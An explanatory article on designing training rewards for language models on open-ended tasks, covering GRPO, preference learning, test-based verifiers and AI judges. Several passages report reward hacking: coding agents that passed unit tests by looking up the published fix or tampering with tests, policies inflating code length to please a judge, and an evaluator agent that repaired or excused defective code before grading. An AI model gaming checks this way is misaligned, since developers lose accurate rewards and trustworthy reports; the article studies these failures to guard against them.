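# Reward design for open-ended language-model tasks without predefined reward functions

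## What a training reward is and why open-ended tasks lack one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system attempts a task, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to make large language models better at particular kinds of work after the models have learned to predict text. For a sum with a known answer, the reward is easy to compute because it can be 1 if the model's answer matches and 0 if it does not. Nobody has such a rule for a web application, a research proposal or an answer to a medical question, so reward design for these tasks means finding a substitute.

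The language model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and running it samples one output according to those probabilities. One complete attempt is called a rollout, which may be a single paragraph or an hour of writing code, running it and reading the error messages. The reward is one number for the whole rollout.

### From rewards to a changed model

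Training needs a baseline to compare rewards with, because a reward of 0.6 is good on a problem where the policy usually scores 0.2 and poor on one where it usually scores 0.9. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network that learns to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced that network with the average score of several attempts at the same prompt. This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training on checkable reasoning problems.

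The procedure is short. The policy produces a group of G rollouts for one prompt, a verifier (any procedure that checks an output and yields a reward) scores each of them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_G}{G}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training raises the probability of every token (the word-pieces a model writes in) in that rollout if the advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

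Suppose a policy answers a problem four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives the right answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones somewhat less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so a grader that adds 0.3 to every answer's reward changes nothing. If it adds 0.3 only to long answers, the policy will become long-winded.

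If all four answers are wrong, the mean reward and every advantage are 0, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. It also learns nothing when all four are right. Bay and Yearick calculate that if the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G answers in a group will be right or all will be wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, that is about 66% of groups of eight. Across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, they put the figure at 44%. *DAPO* (2025) deals with this waste by sampling extra prompts and discarding those whose answers are all right or all wrong. A reward therefore has to distinguish between the outputs a policy actually produces, and even a sound criterion is useless for training if every attempt fails it.

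The original algorithm also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which turns the example's 0.75 and −0.25 into about 1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that this weights questions by their difficulty, and Bay and Yearick find that on Big-Math it raises the share of the training signal going to extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Some later work therefore uses the plain subtraction, including Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. Their own objection is that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, including the wasted steps of a right answer, and that a single number cannot convey the information in an error message.

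### Rewards that a program can check

A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check. The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" dates from *Tulu 3* (2024), where a deterministic function gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and none otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual domains: mathematics, code with unit tests (small programs that check whether other code behaves correctly), formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games.

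Mathematics suits the method especially well, and the best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The policy had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a program compared that answer with the known solution. A second reward, with equal weight, covered formatting. Nobody graded the reasoning. During training, single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run had 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or more than five million scored attempts. Human examiners could not have marked that many, but the program could, with little computation and by the same standard throughout. It gave wrong solutions the same score whether they were fluent or clumsy.

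The check is imperfect, since a lucky guess after faulty reasoning also earns full reward. The problem is small in mathematics, because the person asking mostly wants the right answer. It is larger for code, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong on cases the tests don't cover.

### What makes a task open-ended

Most requests to language models don't resemble competition problems. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's early models. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, and classification and question answering about 18%. The count is old and covers one company's customers, but the paper's illustrative prompts are still familiar. They include requests for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career and for a short story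 about a bear that goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal.

There are countless good stories about a bear, so there is no reference text to match, and resembling a model answer does not make a story better. Whether a program can grade a task does not depend on how hard the task is. A competition problem that nearly everyone fails may be trivial to mark, but no program can grade a limerick, even though almost anyone can write one.

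Success also comes in degrees. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) lists deep research (long reports compiled from many sources), trip planning and creative writing as tasks where people have to judge the outcome and many levels of success are possible. An itinerary with one impossible connection is flawed but still has some value, and a pass-or-fail reward can't represent that. If every itinerary in the group has some flaw, all of them score 0 and the update is zero.

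The hardest part is that the request leaves out much of what the user wants. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, observes that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample shows them what they omitted. Someone who asks for a booking page does not think to add that the form should keep its contents when the visitor presses "back". They realize they wanted this only when the form comes up empty. Writing the check more carefully cannot fully solve the problem, because users cannot yet state some of what it should test.

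DeepSeek ran into these limits when it trained a general-purpose model after DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had done very well at mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, the company instead used human-annotated training examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

When a task has no rule for scoring outputs, the established approach is to ask people which of two outputs is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. Later papers often treat *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) as the starting point. It addressed goals that a person can recognize but cannot put into a formula, such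 as a backflip by a simulated robot. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, a neural network learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on the network's predictions. About an hour of human time was enough to train the new behaviors, and the method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Turning choices into scores takes a statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. Each output has a hidden score $s$, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

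$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

With equal scores, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players to predict how often the stronger one wins. A reward model is a network that produces such scores. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing $-\log P(\text{preferred beats rejected})$ over all the recorded pairs. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions, so the scores have no natural zero. This doesn't affect the group-relative update, which also uses only differences.

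Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instruction-following in 2022. Their contractors first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs). The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, they used PPO to train the policy to increase the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained model. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the disagreement must be carelessness and some must be real difference in taste, but the comparisons do not distinguish the two.

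Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, starts from the same objective: maximize the reward minus β times the policy's drift from a fixed reference model. The best possible policy under that objective has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

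$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $y$ the answer. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a score that the policy's own probabilities supply. For an answer A it is $s_A = \beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}$, with both probabilities taken for the given prompt, and training can fit such scores to the labeled pairs directly:

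$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

where A is the preferred answer, B the rejected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Say training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. With β = 1 the policy now implies an 80% chance of the choice the person made. With β = 0.1 it implies only 53%, and the policy has to move much further from the reference to fit the same label.

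DPO is much simpler to run because the policy doesn't have to generate anything during training. But DPO is limited by the format of its data. Zhao and colleagues prove that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can produce a policy much worse than the best one available.

### Proxies and how to judge them

A proxy reward is the number that training uses to stand in for the quality people care about, such as a reward model's score or a test suite's result. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising that quality. In an often-cited example, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course.

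*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0, while the true reward scores them 1 to 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so an incomplete proxy can be safe, though it rarely is. The paper proves that, among all policies that may act at random, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward avoids every reversal only if one of the two reward functions rates all policies equally.

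This standard is strict because it counts reversals that training might never encounter. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability does not determine whether the trained policy performs well. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice, under which hacking has occurred when the policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. Developers would like to make this comparison, but it requires a measure of the true reward, which open-ended tasks lack.

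Every available reward is a proxy, so the practical question is how good a proxy it is. In June 2026 the Qwen team, who build Alibaba's language models, proposed three tests. Scalability is whether the signal is easy enough to produce in the quantities that training needs. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it reflects. Robustness is whether its judgments stay reliable on varied and adversarial outputs as the policy grows stronger and optimizes against it. According to the team, each common verifier passes two of the three tests.

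| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| Language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger policy can exploit it |
| Human expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

The entries are rough. The Qwen team themselves describe agents that passed unit tests by retrieving the published fix or tampering with the tests, so the qualifier "relatively" matters. A judge's faithfulness surely depends on the information it is given, such as a rubric, a list of written criteria for the task. Human judgment is not a fixed standard either, since contractors agree 73% of the time. Still, the scheme explains why mathematics came first: matching a final answer takes little compute, is hard to fool and covers nearly everything the user wants. Under this scheme, robustness also depends as much on the policy as on the verifier.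 A judge that gives sound rewards to a weak model may give bad ones to its stronger successor, and the Qwen team conclude that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy improves.

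## Rewards from running the output: tests, simulated use and evaluator agents

Running a program provides evidence that reading its code does not, such as whether it crashes, what it prints, and what appears when a visitor presses a button. The amount of judgment needed to turn this execution feedback into a numerical reward depends on the task. For a bug in an existing project, a test suite can often supply the reward on its own. For a web page, an evaluator has to decide whether the screen shows what the user asked for. For a whole program written from a description, the evaluator must first work out what to check.

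### From a merged change to a pass-or-fail reward

Many pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub respond to an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, and contain both a fix and tests for it. Once the project's maintainers have merged such a request, it provides everything needed for a training task. The issue is the prompt, the project before the fix is the starting point, and the tests are the verifier. The policy edits the project without seeing these tests. It earns a reward of 1 if the new tests pass and the older ones still do, and 0 otherwise.

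*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the pipeline that produces such tasks for the Qwen models. A language model splits each merged change into a fix patch (the edits to the program) and a test patch (the edits to the tests), and the pipeline drops changes that have no tests. An agent (a language model that can run commands) then adds the test patch to the old version of the project, installs the project's dependencies, and writes a script that reports pass or fail. It has tools to apply and remove the fix patch, so it can try the script on both versions. The pipeline accepts the script only if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the repaired one; otherwise the agent writes another. On a held-out set, these retries raised the share of changes that became working tasks from 82.6% to 94%.

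Describing a similar pipeline, *MEnvAgent* (2026) explains that a failure before the fix confirms that the bug occurs in the environment, and a pass afterwards confirms that the known fix removes it. Without the initial failure, a policy could collect the reward by changing nothing, and without the later pass, there might be no way to earn the reward, in which case the policy would learn nothing from the task.

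A script can meet the fail-then-pass condition without running the program, by searching the source files for a phrase that the official fix adds. Such a script would accept a broken patch that contains the phrase and reject a working patch that doesn't. Chen and colleagues therefore have a language model inspect each script and reject those that only match text. When Claude Opus 4.5 built the environments for 320 sample changes, 85% of its scripts met the condition, but only about 78% did so by executing the code. The full pipeline produced 807,693 tasks from 33.3 million pull requests.

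### Correct fixes that fail and wrong ones that pass

The fail-then-pass condition checks the tests on only two versions of the program, but in training the same tests have to grade thousands of new patches. They can pass a wrong patch (a false positive), so that training reinforces a mistake, or fail a correct one (a false negative), so that training discourages correct solutions.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how little the two-version check guarantees when language models write the tests. They collected 82,579 patches from coding agents on 619 tasks. The best configuration produced tests that failed on the buggy program and passed on the official fix for 59.29% of tasks. The tests also accepted the correct patches and rejected the incorrect ones for only 9.21% of tasks. Tests that a project's own developers wrote are probably better, but they have the same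 weakness because the developers had one particular repair in mind.

*The Verification Horizon* gives examples from real repositories of coding tasks with faulty tests or instructions. One task has a five-word instruction to write code that deletes a dataset, but its test passes only if the output message matches exactly, including a typo. Another is to fix a physics package that fails to import when an optional library is missing, but the tests check plasma calculations, so fixing the import doesn't affect the result. In a third, the whole instruction is "do-while loop", but the tests also require support for operators that the instruction doesn't mention. In another task, the instruction itself is faulty because it relies on comments in a private Slack channel.

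To find such tasks automatically, the Qwen team built a quality judge, an agent that receives the task description, the working repository and the test script. It can open files and run commands before deciding whether the instruction is clear enough for an engineer to attempt a meaningful fix and whether the tests check what the instruction asks for. The team compared its answers with those of human annotators using precision (the share of tasks approved by the judge that the annotators also approved) and recall (the share of tasks approved by the annotators that the judge also approved).

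When given worked examples and the official fix, the judge had 100% precision and 83% recall on clarity. On whether the tests matched the instruction, it had 76% precision and 87% recall, so the annotators considered about a quarter of the tasks it approved to be mismatched. Matching is harder to assess because the judge has to infer from the code which behavior the tests cover. Access to the official fix raised recall on matching from 79% to 87% but lowered precision from 79% to 76%, perhaps because tests look more reasonable to someone who already knows the solution.

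The team then trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model by reinforcement learning with and without the filter. The filtered run did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real repository issues, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified, a set that human reviewers had already screened. The judge also rated a far larger share of tasks as low-quality among those a Qwen model never solved in repeated attempts than among those it solved often, so some of the tasks that seemed hardest were actually broken.

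Given that finding, either better labels or easier tasks could explain the improvement. A filter that removes many never-solved tasks also leaves more groups with mixed rewards to learn from.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, separated the two explanations. They audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of tasks from GitHub, one test condition at a time. Claude and GPT models flagged conditions that a correct fix might fail. A flag counted as an error only if an agent could write an alternative fix that followed the issue but failed the tests when run. Of 2,001 tasks judged this way, 55% had at least one such error. In a training sample drawn from the collection, the share was 74% among tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts and 20% among those it sometimes solved. In one case, adding one sentence stating the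 missing requirement raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

Such an error does harm when the policy sometimes solves the task, and these cases supplied 19.5% of the groups that changed the policy. When the tests reject every reasonable patch, every rollout scores 0, so the error wastes computation but doesn't teach the policy anything false. Never-solved tasks with this flaw made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups that changed the policy.

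In one example, the task was to resolve an issue in the data-analysis library pandas by adding a warning for users who pass data in an outdated form. The issue didn't specify the wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence that the library's developers had chosen. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the developers' sentence passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. Training therefore favored those two rollouts over the other six, which made the policy better at recalling the developers' sentence.

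Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model on sets of 512 tasks with matched difficulty. After training on audited tasks, it solved 62.6% of the held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified and 56.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 60.2% and 53.5% after training on the original tasks. Averaged over both benchmarks, the audited set improved the base model by 3.9 points, the unfiltered original set by 1.4, and a set that dropped the never-solved tasks without an audit by 0.9. There were only three runs per set, and their results overlap on each individual benchmark. Even so, this is the more direct evidence that the gain comes from correct labels and not just from easier tasks.

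False positives have proved harder to remove. On the audited tasks, 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong, even though the researchers counted a patch as wrong only when they could run a script that exposed something it had broken. They turned these scripts into new tests, which caught about a quarter of the false positives. Training with the stricter tests lowered the reward but hardly changed the policy's behavior, and the held-out scores did not change detectably. Those scores could not have shown a drop in false positives, because the benchmarks' own tests also pass wrong patches.

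Stricter tests also bring back the opposite error, rejecting correct patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes how a project called SWE-ABS strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The project's researchers reviewed all 500 tasks and found 53 whose added tests depended on details of the official fix, so they revised or deleted those tests. The strengthened tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. Added tests therefore need to be checked too. Testing the final program also cannot show whether the policy wrote the fix or looked it up online, so the Qwen team added a separate monitor of the policy's behavior.

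### Operating a web page

Tests can confirm that a web page loads and that a function returns the right total, but they provide little evidence about whether the text is readable, the animation stutters or the page looks the way the user described. For tasks on a website's front end (the part visitors see and use), *The Verification Horizon* therefore replaces the test suite with a language model that scores the page against a checklist.

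The simpler version is a static judge that receives the user's request, the source code and several screenshots, including one of the page with its collapsed sections opened. It scores each checklist item from 0 to 10. The checklists average 25.9 items per task. About 38% of the items concern function and 19% content, and the rest cover appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

The team compared this judge with people on 671 tasks, using pages by eight models. The judge and the people agreed well on which models were better, with a Spearman rank correlation (where 1 means an identical order) of 0.81 for one judge model and 0.905 for another. The reported Kendall correlations of 0.714 and 0.786 mean that the judges ordered 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models as people did.

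Agreement on single comparisons was much worse. Over 15,698 head-to-head comparisons, the judge agreed with people between 34% and 41% of the time, depending on the judge model and its instructions. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time even if ties count as a third outcome. Of the two judge models, the one that ranked the eight models better did worse on single comparisons.

The two results are compatible because errors for and against a model cancel out over hundreds of tasks. Training, however, relies on individual comparisons, since a rollout's advantage depends on how it compares with others for the same prompt. Random errors slow learning but average out over many groups, while a consistent bias remains. Policies trained on the team's static judges, for example, learned to write ever longer code to get higher scores.

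A static judge also has to guess at behavior. A screenshot shows one state of the page, and the menu that fails to open looks the same as one that works. The interactive judge settles such questions by using the page, in a fixed sequence:

1. A preprocessing step loads the page and extracts its structure, its current state and the keys it responds to. It also prepares a checklist divided into critical points and details.
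2. A language model, the action planner, writes out a complete list of actions. It chooses from a fixed set that includes clicking, scrolling, filling in a form, hovering and pressing a key.
3. A program carries out the list in a real browser. It records the screen, the changes to the page and any error messages after each action.
4. Another language model looks at frames from the recording, together with the source code, and scores the page against the checklist.

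A booking form that loses its contents when the visitor presses "back" may have code that looks complete and may look right in every screenshot. A judge that fills in the form, moves on and returns would catch the fault, but only if the planner thinks of that sequence and the checklist requires the form to keep its contents. Using the page gives the judge better evidence about the criteria it already has, but doesn't add any that the user forgot to mention.

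The plan is also fixed before the first click. A human tester would close an unexpected pop-up and carry on, but the program continues with its remaining actions, which may no longer make sense. The Qwen team accepted this limitation because an agent that decides each step after seeing the result of the last one uses much more compute over the thousands of sessions that training needs, and its mistakes accumulate within each session.

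In reinforcement learning, the interactive judge led to higher test scores than either of two static judges, and the length of the code stayed stable. The team also used the interactive judge for rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which a model produces several outputs per prompt, the judge picks the best one, and the model learns to imitate it. With four outputs per prompt, this raised the score of an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus from 78 to 84 on a human-scored benchmark. Its rating on QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark, rose from 1509 to 1545. If these ratings work like chess ratings, the 36-point gain means the fine-tuned model would win about 55% of comparisons with the earlier version.

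The human-scored result is more convincing. The team ran its reliability study of the interactive judge on QwenWebBench, so a gain there may largely show that the judge gives high scores to pages like those it selected. Noise is a smaller concern, because scoring the same recordings five times gave ratings with a standard deviation of 8.5 points for one model and 11.4 for another, well below the 36-point gain. However, each rating averages 300 tasks, so the reward for a single page must be far less steady. Both benchmark results compare the fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning. A control trained to imitate randomly chosen outputs would show how much of the six-point gain came from the judge's choices and how much from additional training.

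### An agent that inspects a whole repository

Some tasks require writing an entire program. The policy gets a description of what the software should do and how other programs will call it, and decides everything else, including the files and internal structure. A thorough test suite might need hundreds of cases, and different designs will break in different places. *The Verification Horizon* assigns the checking to an evaluator agent, which turns the description into a checklist of requirements, examines the repository and reports both the share of requirements met and an overall quality score. The team mostly relied on the overall score because requirements differ in importance.

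The team checked the evaluator's scores using NL2Repo, a benchmark of 104 such tasks derived from existing projects. Each project has its own test suite, which the evaluator doesn't see. For each task, the team kept up to four repositories by different models, chosen so that their results on the hidden tests varied. The main measure, best-of-N accuracy, is how often the evaluator's highest-scored repository also did best on the hidden tests. With four candidates, picking at random would succeed about a quarter of the time. The team also computed the average loss in test score from choosing the wrong repository, and Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the evaluator orders every pair of repositories as the tests do and 0 if it gets as many pairs wrong as right.

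The evaluator's original instructions were to draw up the checklist, review the code and write a report. Five revisions followed, each in response to a fault in the evaluator's behavior.

| Version | Change | Best-of-N accuracy | Kendall's τ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Run tests as well as reading code | 57.9% | 0.379 | 0.086 |
| v2 | Try the whole program from end to end | 63.9% | 0.420 | 0.088 |
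| v3 | Stay in the role of an examiner | 62.4% | 0.440 | 0.081 |
| v4 | Read only the code that matters | 67.4% | 0.473 | 0.089 |
| v5 | Add detailed rules and prohibitions | 59.6% | 0.471 | 0.098 |

At first, the evaluator often judged code only by reading it, and passed code that looked plausible but didn't work. Version 1 made it run tests, but it mostly tested individual functions, so a repository could score well even if a missing dependency or name clash kept it from starting. Version 2 therefore required the evaluator to try the whole program.

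Version 3 addressed three faults in the evaluator. It sometimes repaired a bug in the repository and then graded the repaired code, ran the repository author's tests instead of writing its own, or dismissed a failed test by arguing that the program's different behavior was acceptable. All three faults raise the score of a defective program. Language models get a great deal of training in fixing and defending code, which may be why the evaluator did so here. Version 4 addressed the evaluator's tendency to read large parts of the repository when it needed only the points where a user or another program enters it. The excess text crowded out what was relevant.

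For version 5 the team wrote longer rules, including exhaustive lists of forbidden commands, and accuracy fell by almost eight points. They suggest that the model could no longer follow so many instructions coherently. This fits the gain from version 4, which came from giving the evaluator less to read. Moderately detailed rules helped a fairly weak evaluator carry out the procedure, but more detail than that distracted it from the procedure.

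The drop may be smaller than it looks. In a later comparison with the version 4 instructions, what appears to be the same model reached 62.6% on a slightly different set of usable reports, almost five points below its result in the table. Between versions 4 and 5, Kendall's τ hardly changed, although the average loss and the correlation with test scores both worsened. The team tried the five versions with only one model, so a stronger evaluator might have handled the longer rules.

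Changing the evaluator model made as much difference as revising its instructions. With version 4 of the instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best repository 70.4% of the time, Qwen 3.7 Plus 67.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. Claude's τ of 0.579 means it ordered roughly four in five pairs correctly, ignoring ties. The repositories it scored 8 or higher, the threshold for acceptable quality, averaged only 0.615 on the hidden tests. Its approval is therefore weak evidence that a program works, though some of the disagreement must come from the tests, which can reject valid alternative solutions, as they do in bug fixing.

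The best evaluator depends on how training uses its scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro was clearly worse than Qwen 3.7 Plus at ranking, but the repositories it scored 8 or higher did slightly better on the hidden tests than those Qwen scored 8 or higher (0.611 against 0.595). A developer who only wants to discard poor examples could reasonably use DeepSeek. For reinforcement learning, the evaluator also has to order the attempts correctly and spread out their scores. If every attempt is flawed and gets a 3, the scores may be accurate and still produce no update.

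The team has tested the evaluator's effect on training only by using it to filter data. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 Turbo on complete solutions written by a stronger model. Training on about 9,100 solutions that the evaluator had approved raised the score on repository building from 11.41 to 23.52, while the same number of randomly chosen solutions raised it to 21.61. Training for longer on all 19,050 solutions raised it to 24.75. Filtering therefore helped when the amount of data was fixed, but doubling the data helped more. The 1.91-point advantage from filtering is also small compared with the changes between checkpoints in the run on all the data, where the score fell by two points and then rose by 3.6.

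### Choosing a verifier for each kind of task

A developer who trains one model on many tasks can use several of these methods. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers, phones and browsers by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Its training used three sources of reward. One was a short script that read the score, level or remaining lives directly from a running browser game. Another was a language model that compared the agent's answers to browsing questions with known answers, which takes some judgment because a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

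The third group consisted of general tasks on 690 websites, with neither a script nor a reference answer. For these, ByteDance used UI-TARS-2 itself as an outcome reward model, which scores whether an attempt succeeded based on a record of it. The model received the full text history but only the last five screenshots, because more would not fit. If the agent ticked the wrong box early in a long form, the reward model could detect the mistake only if the agent's text mentioned it or one of those screenshots showed it.

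On 300 human-labeled attempts, the reward model achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 83.8 out of 100. It accepted a relatively high share of failed attempts as successes. Reinforcement learning still raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, from 83.7% to 88.2%, and on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software, from 43.0% to 47.5%. The researchers inspected rewards by hand and saw no substantial reward hacking. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show what the outcome reward model contributed.

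ByteDance's explanation is that a failed attempt can still contain many correct steps. If the agent finds the right shop, product and size but enters the wrong quantity, a mistaken reward mostly reinforces good actions. That is plausible for long tasks with one error near the end. But the same reward also reinforces the error, and if the reward model regularly misses a certain kind of error, training does not discourage it. A verifier that shares the policy's origins may well miss the same errors as the policy.

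*Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits the rewards within a single skill. Its model answers questions about sports by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. The model explores the database, runs queries and corrects them when they fail. For questions that have a reference query, the verifier runs both queries and compares the results. It ignores the order of the rows unless the question asks for one, and an empty result earns no reward. The wording of the query doesn't matter, which avoids the problem with exact sentences that spoiled some of the GitHub tests.

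Certain questions come in two stages. Let $s_1$ be 1 if the result of the first stage matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and $s_2$ the same for the second. The reward is

$$R = 0.7\,s_1 + 0.3\,s_1 s_2$$

so the second stage counts only after success in the first, and the possible rewards are 0, 0.7 and 1. Suppose that one of four rollouts completes the first stage and none completes the second. An all-or-nothing reward would give four zeros and no update. This one gives 0.7, 0, 0, 0, and the policy learns from its partial success.

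Open-ended questions, such as why a team's defense has declined, have no reference query. Instead, a language model receives the request and the sequence of queries and results. It checks whether the queries were valid and covered what the user asked, and whether the search was efficient, then labels the question resolved or unresolved. The verifier runs this evaluation three times and uses the fraction of "resolved" labels as the reward, which can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A majority vote would not distinguish a unanimous decision from a split one. For both kinds of question, a positive reward becomes 0 if the attempt breaks the required format.

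The judge reads the queries but not the written answer. An analysis that retrieved the right figures and then misreported them could receive full reward, so another part of the system has to check the answer.

Reinforcement learning, applied after several rounds of fine-tuning, added little on the company's own sports questions. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 97.8% on routine questions and from 70.7% to 74.0% on the 100 hard ones, a gain of about three questions. Results on public benchmarks varied widely. The score fell from 32.3% to 31.9% on one of the three parts of LiveSQLBench, but rose from 28.4% to 54.0% on the smaller version of BIRD-Interact, where the model must also ask a simulated user to clarify vague requests. BIRD-Interact gives 1 point for completing both parts of a task, 0.7 for the first part alone and 0 otherwise. The training reward for two-stage questions uses the same values,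 which probably accounts for some of the gain.

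## Rewards from measured results: experiments and forecasts

An idea for training language models faster has no reference answer or test suite, but a researcher can try it and time the run. Similarly, anyone can grade an election forecast after the vote. In both cases the reward is a measurement, so nobody has to describe a good answer in advance. But experiments are expensive and events take time to happen, so an alternative is to ask an expert, or a language model standing in for one, how good the idea looks instead of measuring the result.

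### Expert ratings before and after the experiment

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested such opinions by having researchers carry out ideas that experts had already rated. The ideas, all new ways of prompting language models, came from an earlier blind comparison in which experts had scored proposals by an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than proposals by human researchers. The team recruited 43 researchers and gave each a random idea from their preferred topics. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 received an AI idea. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the method, and they spent 103 hours on average carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects.

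| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas led by 1.17 points on expected effectiveness before the experiments, but the human ideas led by 0.66 points afterwards. The larger drop in the AI scores is statistically significant on all four criteria, because each idea is compared with its own earlier score. The reversal is less certain, because the final differences could be due to chance when the analysis uses one average score per idea.

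In training, a reward mostly has to rank one model's ideas against each other, and the ratings given before the experiment were little use for that either. On most criteria, an idea's scores before and after the experiment were only weakly correlated. The AI ideas rated most exciting beforehand tended to be among those rated less exciting afterwards.

The reviewers' comments suggest why. People who rated a bare proposal often assumed that the method would work, and some wrote that their score depended on it. People who rated a finished project looked at the results and also noticed missing baselines, weak metrics and heavy computing requirements. The researchers' changes to the ideas explain little of the gap. Both groups of ideas averaged about three changes each, and reviewers found them equally faithful to the original proposals. Six AI ideas lost a planned evaluation by human raters because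 it was too slow and expensive, but Si and colleagues got the same result when they excluded those six.

The study covers cheap prompting ideas from an older model. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares proposals by six newer models with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts in a blind review rated the AI proposals closest to the papers on presentation and furthest below them on expected success. Expected success is still an opinion, but the result suggests that newer models' proposals also look better than they are.

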